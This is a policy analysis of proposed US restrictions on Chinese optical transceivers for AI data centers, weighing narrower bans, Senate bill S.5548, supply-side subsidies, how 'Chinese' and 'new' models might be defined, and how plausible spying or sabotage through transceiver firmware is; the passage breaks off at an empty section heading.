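A ban on all new Chinese models would come when transceivers are already scarce. Officials, senators and lobbyists have suggested restrictions that would cover fewer modules or take effect more slowly, and some in the industry want the government to help other suppliers grow. The government could combine several of these ideas.

### Banning only the fastest modules

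Morgan Stanley told clients in October 2026 that the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese 3.2T modules. Two of Reuters's November sources confirmed that officials were considering this threshold, according to AsiaOne. No one outside the government is known to advocate it. It appeals because buyers would keep every product they buy today, since volume production of 3.2T modules should start only in 2028 and widespread installation in 2029.

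The FCC could write the limit into the definitions attached to a Covered List entry. It already uses a technical limit in the entry for robots, which covers only machines that weigh more than 4.4 pounds. Under such a limit, Chinese companies could keep getting approval for slower modules, including revised versions of today's 800G and 1.6T models. A ban on all new models would stop those approvals.

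The extra time helps only if companies use it. Hyperscalers test and approve suppliers before placing large orders, so with an early announcement they would know which companies to leave out of their 3.2T plans. Coherent, Lumentum and other non-Chinese makers would also have a reason to invest, because their largest competitors could not sell that generation in the United States. But if a rushed American plant takes two to three years, one begun in early 2027 would open in 2029 or 2030, after volume production has started elsewhere.

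AsiaOne notes that the threshold could also avoid antagonizing Beijing. Innolight and Eoptolink would keep their current American business and lose only future sales. But the Chinese embassy in Washington has not drawn that distinction. In November it accused the United States of "abusing state power to unjustifiably suppress Chinese companies", and it could make the same complaint about a ban on future products.

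This narrower measure would still let Chinese 800G and 1.6T modules enter American data centers for years. A module installed at the end of 2028 and used for five years would still be running in late 2033. Speed is a poor way to sort modules by their risk of spying or sabotage, because an 800G module also has a microcontroller and firmware. The threshold fits the argument about dependence better, since it would stop Chinese companies from carrying their lead into the next generation. But Beijing could still cut off the slower modules in the meantime.

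Officials would also have to decide what counts as 3.2T. The 2.4T module that Innolight says it is helping Google develop would fall below the limit. A buyer could also replace one 3.2T link with two 1.6T links, though this would need extra ports and fiber. If officials instead set the limit at 400 gigabits per second per lane, the rule would cover a 1.6T module with four such lanes but not a 3.2T module with sixteen 200-gigabit lanes. If many operators have moved to co-packaged optics by 2029, a rule on plug-in modules may affect fewer links than officials expect.

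### Keeping Chinese modules out of sensitive federal systems

A Senate bill, S.5548, would forbid federal agencies to buy transceivers made by Innolight or Eoptolink for national security systems, which are the computers and networks used for intelligence, military and cryptographic work. Four senators introduced it on 25 September 2026: Republicans John Cornyn of Texas and Dave McCormick of Pennsylvania, and Democrats John Fetterman of Pennsylvania and Ruben Gallego of Arizona.

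Antipov (2026) reports in *Знаете, кто делает две трети оптики для мировых дата-центров* that the restriction extends beyond two brands to the companies' subsidiaries and affiliates, and to devices that contain their firmware, software or components. The secretaries of commerce and defense could add other manufacturers they consider tied to an adversary government. The Commerce Department would have to assess how much other suppliers can produce and draw up a plan for an alternative supply chain.

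Agencies and their suppliers would have five years to comply and could get temporary, renewable waivers for parts with no suitable replacement. The sponsors took this approach from the defense law for fiscal year 2023, in which Congress banned federal purchases of certain chips from the Chinese companies SMIC, ChangXin Memory Technologies and Yangtze Memory Technologies. That ban also allowed five years, so it will not take effect until December 2027.

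The sponsors say they are concerned that advanced transceivers can contain reprogrammable firmware. In a news release summarized in the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *McCormick, Fetterman cosponsor bill to prevent Chinese-made optical transceivers from being used* (2026), they point out that no current law keeps such modules out of sensitive systems across the whole government. The Pentagon's own list already restricts its purchases from Innolight, so the bill would change little for those purchases. It would mainly extend restrictions to Eoptolink, which does not appear to be on that list, and to other agencies' sensitive systems.

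The sponsors also have an interest in promoting American industry. McCormick said the bill would give American manufacturers, including those in his state of Pennsylvania, a chance to build more of the technology at home. Coherent is based in Pennsylvania, and Applied Optoelectronics is based in Texas, Cornyn's state.

The bill would barely touch AI data centers. *1700亿市值蒸发* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that the bill exempts commercial cloud facilities. Citi, an American bank, estimated that purchases for national security systems make up a very small part of the transceiver market. It also said investors generally believe that neither Chinese company is deeply involved in supplying American defense or intelligence agencies.

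This leaves a gap between the bill and one of the arguments for it. Supporters say Beijing could use transceivers to disrupt access to American AI tools and the cloud, according to AsiaOne's *US lawmakers aim to keep China's datacenter tech out of sensitive government* (2026). Those services run mostly in commercial data centers, where operators could keep installing Chinese modules. The headline of Gallego's news release, distributed by Targeted News Service, refers to preventing the use of Chinese transceivers "in the United States", but the line below it limits this to sensitive federal networks.

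Investors reacted as if the bill were much broader. On 28 September, the first trading day after a Chinese holiday, Innolight, Eoptolink and the component maker TFC together lost more than 170 billion yuan (about $25 billion) in market value. Huxiu attributes the fall to nervousness about American policy and to investors cashing in earlier gains, since the bill hardly affects the companies' revenue. It also warns that Washington could later widen the definition of a national security system to include commercial clouds. As described, though, the bill lets the two secretaries add companies, not new kinds of data center, so widening the definition would probably need another law.

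The bill's five-year delay is also long for this industry. If Congress passed the bill in 2027, agencies would not have to comply until 2032, about three years after 3.2T modules are due to be in wide use. The delay makes shortages unlikely, but it lets agencies install Chinese modules until 2032.

The Senate referred the bill to the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, and Reuters mentioned no further progress in November. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If the bill has not passed by then, it lapses and the sponsors must reintroduce it.

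They could also try to attach it to an annual defense bill, as Congress did with the chip ban. In June the House Armed Services Committee approved a related amendment to the 2027 bill from Representative Pat Harrigan, which would stop the Pentagon and its contractors from buying or using Chinese optical fiber, according to Ripon Advance's *Harrigan nails down five amendments in committee-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). The amendment does not cover the transceivers at the ends of the fiber.

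### Targeting companies and adversary countries

CCIA, the technology trade group, wants the FCC to target specific threats instead of every foreign factory. Disruptive Competition Project's *A Tailored Approach to Meet National Security Objectives* (2026), an article on CCIA's policy site, accepts that the government can restrict ZTE's routers after finding the company to be a risk, but asks why a trusted company's router should face the same restriction because it was made in Japan, Taiwan or Mexico. Antipov reports that ITI, which opposes listing transceivers at all, has also asked for restrictions based on specific risks.

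The FCC could follow this advice by naming Chinese manufacturers or by listing only modules produced in adversary countries, but both options would leave gaps. If the rule named Innolight and Eoptolink, smaller Chinese companies could take over their orders. A rule covering modules made in China would miss those from Innolight's plant in Thailand.

The agency has already explored a version that covers ownership. In July it left open a ban on parts from adversary-controlled companies. The earlier notice that raised the idea gave optical transceivers as one example, according to a summary by PolicyRisk, a website that tracks regulation. The notice suggested transition periods of six or twelve months, far shorter than the five years in S.5548.

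Congress could instead give the job to the Commerce Department. A bill announced by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) in June would establish the department's office for reviewing foreign technology in law, put a Senate-confirmed official in charge, and prohibit certain transactions involving technology from foreign adversaries. Washington could then restrict Chinese hardware without relying on the FCC's authority over radio devices.

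CCIA supports its position with an estimate that the FCC's production-location listings will cost American companies about $4.4 billion over five years. The figure comes from CCIA's *The Supply Chain Costs of the FCC's 2026 Covered List Regime*, which covers routers, drones, inverters and robots, but not transceivers.

The study compares the current listings with an alternative in which the FCC would bar production only in adversary countries and keep every existing ban on named companies. It finds that the alternative would cost $4.3 billion less. CCIA keeps the full text behind a password, so outsiders cannot check the study's prices, trade volumes or assumption about how quickly buyers can change suppliers.

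Shutting out friendly countries accounts for roughly 98% of the $4.4 billion cost, which leaves only about $0.1 billion for shutting out adversaries. That is surprisingly little, given that China is a major producer of drones and inverters. The study may assume that buyers can easily find replacements in other countries, or that earlier bans and tariffs have already pushed most Chinese products out of the market.

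Neither assumption would hold for transceivers. Chinese companies earn about 60% of global revenue from data center modules, other suppliers have little spare capacity, and the administration exempted the modules from its 2025 tariffs. An adversary-only rule would therefore impose a far larger share of the cost of a full foreign ban for transceivers than for routers or drones.

Sparing allies would still matter a great deal if officials listed every foreign-made transceiver. Arnold & Porter notes that the FCC may soon extend its production-location listings to transceivers, and each of those listings so far has covered all foreign countries. American companies assemble many of their own modules abroad, and buyers would need those modules even more without Chinese supply. But Reuters described a ban on Chinese modules alone, and CCIA's principle would not help Microsoft and other large buyers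 of Chinese modules under such a ban.

### Paying for an alternative supply

Restrictions on Chinese sales don't build factories elsewhere. Two equipment vendors who spoke anonymously to Fierce Network wanted the government to encourage American production. Both thought tariffs were the wrong tool because they force companies to move without helping them do it.

One vendor cited the federal Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program as a success. The vendor may have benefited from the program, but the mechanism makes sense because the grants create demand and the government can require recipients to spend the money on American-made equipment.

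It would be hard to copy for AI data centers, because hyperscalers build them with their own money. The government could promise to buy American modules for its own systems, but by Citi's account that market is tiny. To guarantee demand on a larger scale, hyperscalers would have to sign long-term contracts with new suppliers, or Congress would have to give them a reason to, such as a tax credit.

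Customers expect to pay a 5–7% premium for American-made equipment, while manufacturers expect 25%, and the gap gives a rough idea of how large that credit might be. On modules that now cost $1 billion, buyers would offer an extra $50–70 million and manufacturers would want $250 million, leaving $180–200 million for somebody to cover. The percentages are one vendor's impression of network equipment in general, so the gap for transceivers could be larger or smaller. Hyperscalers could afford to cover it themselves, because transceivers are a small share of what they spend on a data center, but regional telecom companies might not be able to.

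The CHIPS Act, which an unnamed analyst suggested as a model, lowers the cost of building a factory. A similar program could help Coherent or a contract manufacturer open an assembly plant, but the plant would still need customers willing to pay its prices after the grant ran out, and its suppliers would have to follow it to the US. Government funding for GlobalFoundries' work on 400-gigabit lanes supports the technology inside future modules but does little for assembly and testing, where Chinese companies are strongest.

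The inverter listing is a model for linking a restriction to a subsidy. Since August, inverters that qualify for a federal manufacturing tax credit have no longer counted as foreign. Officials could treat modules from subsidized factories the same way, so their makers would not have to seek a Conditional Approval.

The obstacle is that a subsidy takes longer to work than a restriction. The FCC can list a product the day after it receives a security finding. A subsidy has to pass Congress, an agency has to choose the recipients, and the recipients have to build factories. Unless the restriction also starts late, as it would with a 3.2T threshold or the five-year delay in S.5548, buyers would face the shortage well before the subsidized modules arrived.

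## Whether a transceiver can spy on or disrupt a data center

Supporters of a ban fear data theft, malware and disrupted service, which would require very different capabilities from a module. A module could disrupt service just by ceasing to work, but to steal data it would have to find something valuable in an enormous stream and send it out of the data center.

### How a switch manages its modules

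A module plugs into a device called its host, such as a switch or a server's network card. A fast electrical connection between the two carries the network traffic. A separate two-wire connection carries management messages, typically at about one megabit per second, or roughly a millionth of the speed of an 800G module's traffic.

OIF's *CMIS* (2025), a white paper from an industry group that sets standards for optical networks, explains that the host controls the two-wire connection to the module and uses it to read the module's status and change its settings. The module responds to the host and can signal for attention through a few pins with fixed meanings, but it cannot use the two-wire connection to contact anything beyond the host.

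The host also delivers firmware updates over the two wires. OIF's standard, *Common Management Interface Specification (CMIS) Revision 5.3* (2024), allows an update to replace the main controller's firmware, the signal-processing chip's code, or both. The operator gets a file from the module's maker, and the host sends it to the module in small blocks. Modules usually have room for two copies of their firmware, so the new version can replace the copy that isn't running. The operator then starts the new version, checks that traffic flows normally and makes that version the default. Loading a file can take about an hour, according to Lim and Forsythe's industry seminar *CMIS Command Data Block (CDB)* (2024).

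The operator decides when an update happens but may know little about what is in it. Under the standard, signatures and encryption are up to the module's maker. Lim and Forsythe explain that when engineers designed the process in 2018, equipment vendors wanted to pass the file along without processing it. The standard also includes a warning that hosts should not assume every module fully checks the file it receives.

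### Copying data

Cignal AI sees no genuine security risk from transceivers. It argues that a transceiver has no outside management connection, because the host manages it and the host isn't Chinese. It also argues that a transceiver cannot store or analyze data, particularly at the speed the data moves, and adds that hyperscalers often encrypt the link.

The speed of the traffic is a serious obstacle to spying. Data passing through an 800G module would fill a 16-megabyte memory chip in less than a fifth of a millisecond. Most of the traffic between accelerators consists of partial results, which are numbers that mean little without the rest of the computation. A password or an encryption key would take up only a few dozen bytes, but the module would have to recognize it as it passed through.

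A module would also need a way to send stolen data out of the data center. Its management wires lead only to the host, and its fiber usually leads to another machine in the same building. It might add its own packets to the traffic, but the network would have to carry them to the internet. Operators can block that with firewalls or by keeping the network between accelerators separate.

The best technical reply to Cignal AI is that engineers have already built a transceiver with storage and computing power. *FlexSFP* (Tulumello, Rivitti and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard-size 10-gigabit module with a programmable chip, a small processor and 16 megabytes of flash memory. It is meant to help network operators add filtering and monitoring to old switches. In a test, the design rewrote packets' source addresses at full speed using only 16% of the chip's logic. The researchers also envision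 modules that generate their own traffic and accept new programming over the network.

Companies have sold similar products for years. Lightwave's *JDSU offers PacketPortal cloud-based monitoring and troubleshooting* describes programmable probes inside an ordinary transceiver, and Broadband Technology Report's *JDSU probes the network* adds that the design needed no extra space or power. A later 10-gigabit version captures packets from live traffic, according to Lightwave's *Viavi launches new 10GE smart SFP micro Ethernet probes*. Cisco offers a transceiver-sized sensor that can generate test traffic as well as measure it. Cignal AI is right about ordinary modules, but a buyer can't tell from a module's size alone that it is ordinary.

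Hiding these functions in an AI cluster's modules would be much harder. An 800G module carries 80 times as much traffic as the FlexSFP prototype, which drew about 0.6 watts more than a normal module. If the extra power grew in proportion to speed, an 800G version would need another 50 watts, several times what an 800G module normally uses. Newer chips would reduce that figure, and a spy might need to examine only a small part of the traffic. But Tulumello and colleagues also list size, power and heat as obstacles at 100 gigabits and above, and they leave deep packet inspection to larger devices.

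Instead of adding a chip, a spy could try to use the module's signal-processing chip, which already handles every bit. But most of that chip's circuits do one fixed job, and in most Chinese modules it comes from Marvell or Broadcom. The module's maker would have to get an American chip to do something its designers never intended, or substitute a different chip.

Bulk theft through the modules in an AI cluster is therefore implausible. A specially built module on a slower link is a more realistic danger, especially if the spy wants something small and knows where to look. FlexSFP would cost roughly $250–300 to make, versus about $10 for an ordinary 10-gigabit module, and a government could easily afford that for a few targets. This weakens the case for the reported 3.2T threshold as a defense against spying, because the threshold would ban the modules in which copying data is hardest and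 allow the slower ones.

### What link encryption protects

The encryption Cignal AI refers to is MACsec (Media Access Control security), which protects traffic on an Ethernet link. Extreme Networks' *MACsec Operation* describes how it works between two switches. The first switch encrypts each frame, the unit in which Ethernet sends data, and attaches a check value. The second switch decrypts the frame and uses a secret key to recalculate the value. If the two values differ, it discards the frame.

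When both switches encrypt and authenticate traffic in their own chips, the modules between them handle only encrypted data. A malicious module could not read the contents, and the receiving switch would reject any frame the module altered or forged.

MACsec encryption still leaves the source and destination addresses on each frame readable, according to Nokia, and a module could also observe how much data passes and when. This might reveal which machines are busy, but not what they are computing.

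Nokia also lists denial of service among the threats that MACsec can prevent. MACsec can block attacks that use forged traffic, but it cannot keep a link running if the module turns off its laser.

Traffic is also exposed inside each switch, which decrypts it before sending it on. To avoid this, operators can encrypt data from the sending machine to the receiving one. Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI* recommends combining MACsec with IPsec and UET TSS, two protocols that can protect data across many links.

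These protections depend on where the encryption happens. On long links between data centers, the switch chip has typically encrypted the data, but space on that chip is scarce. Marvell's *MACsec is moving to the module in scale-across networks* describes a cheaper design that moves encryption to the module's signal-processing chip. The module would then receive unencrypted data from the switch and need access to the keys, so MACsec would no longer protect the data from the module. OIF (2026) has started work on a common approach for 1.6T modules with built-in encryption. The change matters less while the leading makers of long-distance modules are outside China, but an operator that relies on MACsec to make a Chinese module safe has to keep the encryption in the host.

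### Planting malware in the host

To make a switch run unauthorized code, a malicious module would have to exploit a bug in the software that the switch uses to interpret the module's data. The management wires do not give the module direct access to the switch's memory or processor. The switch reads information from the module, such as its temperature or serial number, and processes it with its own software.

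Such bugs are possible in any program that handles data from outside. But the switch's maker can look for and fix them without replacing any modules, and it can write the software to reject unexpected responses from a module. If the switch is American, the United States also has much more influence over its design than over the module's.

A module could instead tamper with traffic to attack a server farther along the network, as an attacker who had tapped the cable could. Encryption in the hosts would block most such attacks, and regular software updates would make the rest harder.

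Cignal AI's point that modules lack an outside connection is strong for current data center modules, but it may not hold for all future ones, which may have more contact with the outside. OIF's 2025 white paper mentions work on a management interface based on Ethernet, which also carries ordinary network traffic. Another OIF white paper, on "smart modules", proposes a way to manage advanced modules that depends less on the host's software.

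### Failing on command

Sabotaging a link would not require extra storage, a powerful processor or a way to send data out, because the module's firmware already controls the laser and can turn off individual channels. A remote command might be difficult to deliver, but the maker could put a trigger in the firmware before shipping the module.

A large training job can stall when even a few links fail, and a coordinated failure could affect far more. If one maker supplied half of the 393,216 modules in an all-fiber network for 65,536 accelerators, and they all failed together, technicians would have to replace almost 200,000. At a minute each, 50 technicians could finish in just under three days of nonstop work if the operator had enough spares, but few operators would keep that many.

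Operators can partly protect themselves against a malicious update by testing updates on a few modules first, and modules that hold two copies of their firmware can return to the old version. Neither these precautions nor encryption would protect against a harmful function that was in the firmware from the beginning and had never run.

The strongest reason to doubt this scenario is that it would hurt China. Foreign customers would probably never trust the manufacturer again, so Beijing could use the method only once and would probably save it for a serious crisis, as it would an export cutoff.

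The risk of depending on Chinese transceivers is harder to dismiss than the risk of data theft, because an export cutoff would not require any tampering. Engineers can judge whether a module could steal data by examining its memory, processor and connections, but they cannot tell from this whether its maker will be allowed to ship the next order. Cignal AI's technical argument does not address the risk of a cutoff.

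### Evidence of tampering

There appears to be no publicly documented case in which someone used a compromised plug-in transceiver to spy on or sabotage a network. The closest published work concerns other equipment:

- *Security of Electrical, Optical and Wireless On-Chip Interconnects* (2023) surveys research on malicious circuits that eavesdrop on optical links or alter their messages. These links are inside a chip, where an attacker faces different constraints.
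- *Interdiction in Practice* (2019) demonstrates a hidden hardware modification in a high-security USB drive. It also recounts allegations, based on Edward Snowden's leaks, that the US National Security Agency intercepted network equipment in transit to install backdoors.
- *MIRAGE* (2023) cites a government advisory about BlackTech, a hacking group linked to China. The group could modify router firmware without detection and used trusted connections between routers to move from companies' foreign subsidiaries to its main targets.

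The BlackTech case is the most relevant to China's intentions, since hackers linked to the country attacked network hardware through its firmware. It is less relevant to what a transceiver can do, because it involved routers. Unlike an ordinary transceiver, a router has an operating system and chooses where to send traffic.

US officials appear to have published no evidence of tampering with transceivers. Unnamed sources made public the officials' concerns about theft, malware and disruption. Schuman describes the risk as valid but hypothetical for now.

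The government may have classified evidence, and a dormant function in firmware could go unnoticed until someone used it. But almost any Chinese device with firmware could contain such a function, so this risk doesn't explain why transceivers should be restricted before other products. If transceivers are added to the Covered List, the security finding behind the entry may give a fuller explanation.

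### Security measures short of a ban

The government or the hyperscalers could require hosts to encrypt traffic on every link that uses a Chinese module. This would deal with most of the risk that a module could steal or tamper with traffic. The hosts would have to encrypt at full speed, and Marvell points out that space on a switch chip for the necessary circuits is expensive.

A digital signature on firmware shows who approved the file and that nobody has changed it since. If the Chinese manufacturer holds the signing key, the signature protects the buyer from outside hackers but not from the manufacturer or a government that gives it orders. To guard against them, the buyer, or a company it trusts, would have to review the firmware and add its own signature, and the module would have to refuse any file without that signature. OIF began defining a common package for firmware updates in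 2025, which could make this rule easier to apply across brands.

The 2024 version of the management standard also added commands for authenticating modules. These can help an operator detect a counterfeit or a module that someone swapped during shipping, but they cannot show that a genuine module is harmless.

Inspection works best at catching hardware changes made to many modules. Suppose a manufacturer hid an extra chip in 1% of its modules. An inspector who took apart 300 randomly chosen modules, and could recognize the chip, would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one module in 10,000 had the chip, the chance would fall to 3%. A spy might need only a few modules in the right places, so sampling could easily miss them.

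Sabotaging many modules through their firmware would leave no extra chip to find. But modules of the same model generally run the same firmware, so one thorough review could cover all of them if the operator can confirm that each runs the reviewed version. That may be difficult, because the standard doesn't require modules to let a host read their firmware back, and Lim and Forsythe note that makers may not want to allow it for security reasons. A large buyer could make this access, and the source code, a condition of its orders.

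A review could also find accidental flaws. *MIRAGE* notes that developers sometimes put old code with known vulnerabilities into new firmware. Modules from any country could have this problem, so replacing the Chinese ones would not solve it. *Security Testing of Optical Networking Equipment*, a project at the Swedish university KTH, treats testing as the first line of defense for optical networks, though it focuses on systems larger than individual modules.

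Operators could also buy simpler modules. In September 2025, OIF announced a standard for linear optics, which leave out the signal-processing chip and rely on the host's chip instead. These modules have no digital chip in the path of the traffic, so copying data would be much harder without adding one. They still have a microcontroller, which could shut the module off.

To limit the damage from a coordinated failure, operators could divide parallel links among several manufacturers and keep more spares. If half the links between two layers of switches used modules from a company outside China, a failure of all the Chinese modules would slow the cluster without disconnecting the layers. This would work only if the operator could find enough non-Chinese modules.

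## What would count as new and as Chinese

A data center operator that wants non-Chinese modules may find it hard to tell which ones qualify. A company from Suzhou may assemble a module in Malaysia around American chips, while an American company may assemble one in China. The reported ban would apply only to new models, but the industry constantly revises its products, so it is also unclear which models would count as new. Cignal AI raised both questions on the day Reuters first reported the draft, and officials have still not answered them publicly.

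### Three ways to define a Chinese module

Officials could name the companies in an entity-based listing. Listing Innolight, for example, would cover the group's subsidiaries and affiliates in any country. The FCC would then have to decide who "produced" a given module. The FCC's *Third Report and Order and Third Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the July document also known as FCC 26-50, says the agency weighs all the circumstances, including who had substantial responsibility for, or control over, the design, development, manufacture or assembly. A device can have more than one producer, and if a listed company assembles a module entirely from other firms' approved parts, the module still counts as that company's product.

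Innolight therefore could not escape such a listing by changing factories or brand names. It could try licensing a design to an independent manufacturer. The FCC has said it would not treat a design's origin as the sole factor, so this might work if the manufacturer really took over the engineering and firmware.

Alternatively, officials could ban modules made in China, whoever owns the factory. No Covered List entry has singled out one country of manufacture, so there is no settled definition of "made in China" to use. Customs officials generally assign a product to the country where it last changed substantially, such as where parts became a finished device. Guancha's *不少对美“光模块禁令”的解读，混淆了一些概念* (2026), an analysis from a Chinese news site, points out that the FCC has no such general rule. Moving final assembly to Southeast Asia might not be enough to change a module's origin.

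The finding on routers gives some support to this warning because it counts design and development as production, along with manufacturing and assembly, according to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Consumer Grade Routers to Covered List*. Under that definition, a module designed in Suzhou could count as Chinese even if it was assembled in Malaysia.

Cignal AI considers any rule based on country of origin easy to get around. That is true if the rule considers only final assembly. A rule that also considered design would be harder to avoid, because engineering teams are harder to move than assembly lines, but also harder to apply. In July the FCC asked whether a device should count as foreign if even one employee based abroad had worked on its design.

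The broadest option is to cover all foreign production, as the inverter and robot listings do. Those listings exempt only a "domestic end product" under the Buy American rules, which set a 65% threshold for American parts. The FCC has tentatively concluded that "produced in a foreign country" should have this meaning generally, and has asked whether to apply it to future entries. A transceiver entry like this would cover every Chinese factory, but also the Asian factories that supply American companies.

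### How five modules would fare

The table shows whether each test would bar a new model. It assumes that the company listing names Innolight, that the made-in-China test depends on final assembly, and that nobody has obtained a Conditional Approval.

| Module | Named companies | Made in China | Any foreign production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innolight module made in Suzhou | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| TeraHop module assembled in Malaysia with American chips and lasers | Yes, if TeraHop is an affiliate or Innolight is a producer | No | Yes |
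| Innolight-built module that a US switch maker sells under its own brand | Yes | Only if Innolight assembled it in China | Yes |
| Coherent module assembled in China | No | Yes | Yes |
| Module assembled in the United States with Chinese passive parts | No | No | Only if American parts are 65% or less of component costs |

A listing of Innolight would probably cover the TeraHop module that Cignal AI uses as an example. Innolight treats TeraHop as part of its group, and American parts in the module would not change who produced it. Cignal AI also asks what would happen if Cisco relabeled an Innolight module. The FCC says a new label does not change the status of covered equipment, though the agency might struggle to find out who built the module.

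A made-in-China test would bar the Coherent module but not the TeraHop one. This makes little sense if officials fear Beijing could order a Chinese company to tamper with its products, but more sense if they fear an export cutoff, since China can stop goods at its border whoever made them. Even then, Beijing could pressure the Chinese owner of a factory in Malaysia.

The American-assembled module is the closest case. Suppose its parts cost $100, including $15 for Chinese lenses, filters and isolators. If everything else is American, the domestic share is 85% and the module passes. But Marvell and Broadcom rely on outside manufacturers, mainly in Taiwan, for their advanced chips. If the signal-processing chip costs $25 and counts as foreign, the domestic share drops to 60% and the module fails, even though American companies designed the chip, made the laser and assembled the module.

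The FCC could be more lenient or stricter than this. The Buy American rules have exceptions for some off-the-shelf commercial products, which might exempt the module. Element, a product-testing company, says that a few basic foreign parts, such as resistors, do not put a US-built product on the Covered List. Lenses might get the same treatment, but Element warns that this does not apply to logic-bearing parts such as processors. On the other hand, the FCC has asked about a standard under which "all or virtually all" components would have to be American. The Chinese lenses alone could then disqualify the module.

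### Which test officials might choose

Arnold & Porter expects a listing of all foreign-made transceivers, in line with the four earlier category listings. Based on the Reuters report, Cignal AI thinks the measure may target companies. Guancha interprets the same report to mean that the plan might first restrict all new foreign models and then exempt many suppliers from outside China.

If Guancha is right, the disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the entry would take the form Arnold & Porter predicts but, after the exemptions, would mostly affect Chinese companies. That would explain why Reuters's sources spoke of a ban on Chinese modules, and something similar has already happened with routers. This design seems the most likely, although all four precedents date from the past year and the security agencies could word a new finding differently.

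American module makers have the most at stake in this choice. If officials name Chinese companies, Coherent and Lumentum can keep introducing new models from their Asian factories. If officials instead list all foreign production, those models will need exemptions just as buyers are looking for substitutes, and the Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security will decide, product by product, how much of the non-Chinese supply can enter the country.

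### When a revision becomes a new model

Suppose Innolight redesigns an 800G module that is already on sale, using a cheaper signal-processing chip, a laser from a second supplier and a smaller circuit board. Before a listing, it could test the revised version and sell it under the ordinary rules. After a listing, the revision would fall under the FCC's ban on modifying covered equipment, which applies to any change in "design, circuitry or construction", however minor. The revised module would need a new authorization, which the FCC would have to refuse. Customers could still buy the older, more expensive version.

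The same would happen to a revised 1.6T module, so Cignal AI is right that revised and cost-reduced modules would count as new. Permission to keep selling existing models would lose value as those models aged.

Moving production can also count as a modification. In the FCC's example, a drone that was made in the United States when it was certified becomes covered equipment if the manufacturer moves production abroad. The same would apply to a transceiver if all foreign-made transceivers were listed. The example does not settle whether a company could move production of an approved model from one foreign country to another. If that were also forbidden, Coherent could not move production of an existing module from its Chinese factory to Malaysia, which officials would presumably want it to do.

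It might be hard to prove which version came first. If a company authorized its module through a Supplier's Declaration of Conformity, the FCC has no record of the design, so inspectors would depend on the company's own paperwork. In July the FCC proposed that companies register these devices, each with a public identification number. That would make it easier to tell an approved module from a later one that looks identical.

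### What waivers have allowed

In other categories, the FCC has issued blanket waivers of its ban on modifications, but these cover only software and firmware and do not permit a redesign. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) introduced the waiver for routers, which allows updates that fix security flaws or keep a device compatible with other systems.

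A similar waiver would be awkward for transceivers, because much of the security concern is about firmware. It would let Chinese manufacturers keep sending new code to modules after the government had declared them a risk. But without a waiver, operators might be unable to fix known bugs in equipment they were still allowed to use.

The FCC has granted one-year hardware waivers for routers quickly, but they are narrow. AT&T applied on 11 May 2026 and received an answer four days later. The FCC's *AT&T Services, Inc. Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026) lets AT&T's suppliers substitute memory modules and substrate materials. The FCC's *Sercomm Corporation Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026), issued a week after Sercomm applied, allows it to replace discontinued parts such as diodes, crystals and inductors. Verizon then asked to change much the same parts (FCC, 2026).

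AT&T and Sercomm both promised that the changes would not improve the router's performance or alter what it did. They also promised not to sell the altered router as a separate model or replace an American-made part with a foreign one. The FCC relied on these promises when it concluded that the waivers would not undermine national security.

A transceiver maker that only needed to replace a discontinued crystal could probably meet these conditions. The cheaper 800G module would have more trouble, because the FCC granted the router waivers in response to unavoidable shortages, and the purpose of this redesign is to save money. If the redesign also reduced power consumption, the FCC might see that as better performance. Replacing an American-made laser with a Japanese one would break the promise about American parts. The FCC also wanted to protect the supply of home broadband equipment, so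 transceiver makers would have to persuade it that data center construction deserves similar treatment.

The FCC has proposed letting companies make some minor hardware replacements without a waiver, but its draft appears to contain a mistake. It introduces the exception as covering products in categories listed by place of production, then limits it to products listed by company. Taken literally, this wording would exclude every product. The FCC probably swapped the two terms in the limit, but it would have to correct them before transceiver makers could rely on the exception.

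### Lasers and other components

A ban on transceivers could affect their parts even if it does not name those parts. Under the July order, listing one company's products also blocks similar products from other makers if they contain that company's logic-bearing components. A bare laser, lens or isolator is probably not logic-bearing, because it uses no digital techniques and cannot be reprogrammed.

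The wording of the entry would determine how far this rule extended. If officials listed only optical transceivers from Innolight, the FCC would also refuse other companies' transceivers that contained logic-bearing parts from Innolight. Refusing those transceivers would have little effect, since Innolight mainly sells finished modules and buys its signal-processing chips from American companies.

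But if officials listed all of Innolight's telecommunications equipment, as Congress did with Huawei's, the FCC could also refuse a new American switch that came with Innolight modules installed, because the definition of a logic-bearing component includes whole modules. A listing of all foreign-made transceivers would not have this effect, because the July order applies only to components from named companies.

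Officials could also list transceiver parts directly, as they did with drone parts. The FCC interprets the drone entry to cover only components "designed and intended primarily" for drones, not a general-purpose camera that someone could attach to one. By analogy, a listing of transceiver parts could cover a signal-processing chip designed for 800G modules but not an ordinary microcontroller.

Lasers would be harder to restrict, because a bare laser may not need an equipment authorization. To keep Chinese lasers out of data centers, officials would probably have to bar the modules that contain them. Every module maker that used Chinese lasers, including American companies, would then have to find another source.

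### Co-packaged optics

A ban on transceivers does not fit co-packaged optics well, because the optical parts enter the country inside a switch. A definition based on function could cover these parts, since they do the same job as a plug-in module, but one limited to plug-in devices would not. If the listing covered all foreign-made transceivers, even the functional definition might have little effect, because the switch is the product that needs authorization and the July order would not bar it for containing a foreign optical part.

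Many co-packaged designs keep the laser in a separate plug-in unit at the front of the switch, where it is away from the chip's heat and easy to replace. This unit, called an ELSFP (external laser small form-factor pluggable), is also used with near-packaged optics, in which the optical parts sit beside the switch chip's package instead of inside it. Cignal AI includes ELSFPs assembled in China among the products that a ban on new designs would affect.

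An ELSFP, however, is not a transceiver. It supplies a steady beam of light and carries no data, so no data could be stolen from it. Turning off its light could still disrupt every link it supplies, and China could stop exporting it. Officials who worry about sabotage or dependence therefore have a reason to include ELSFPs, but the entry would need to name them. If it covered only optical transceivers, an operator could switch to co-packaged optics and continue to buy its light sources from China.

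## How fast other suppliers could replace the Chinese ones

Transceiver makers outside China are expanding quickly, but much of their new output will go to data centers that were already planned. To replace Chinese suppliers in the US market, they would have to grow faster than demand, probably for two or three years. A ban limited to 3.2T modules would give them about that much time, while an immediate ban on all Chinese modules would cause a large shortage.

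### What the American module makers are adding

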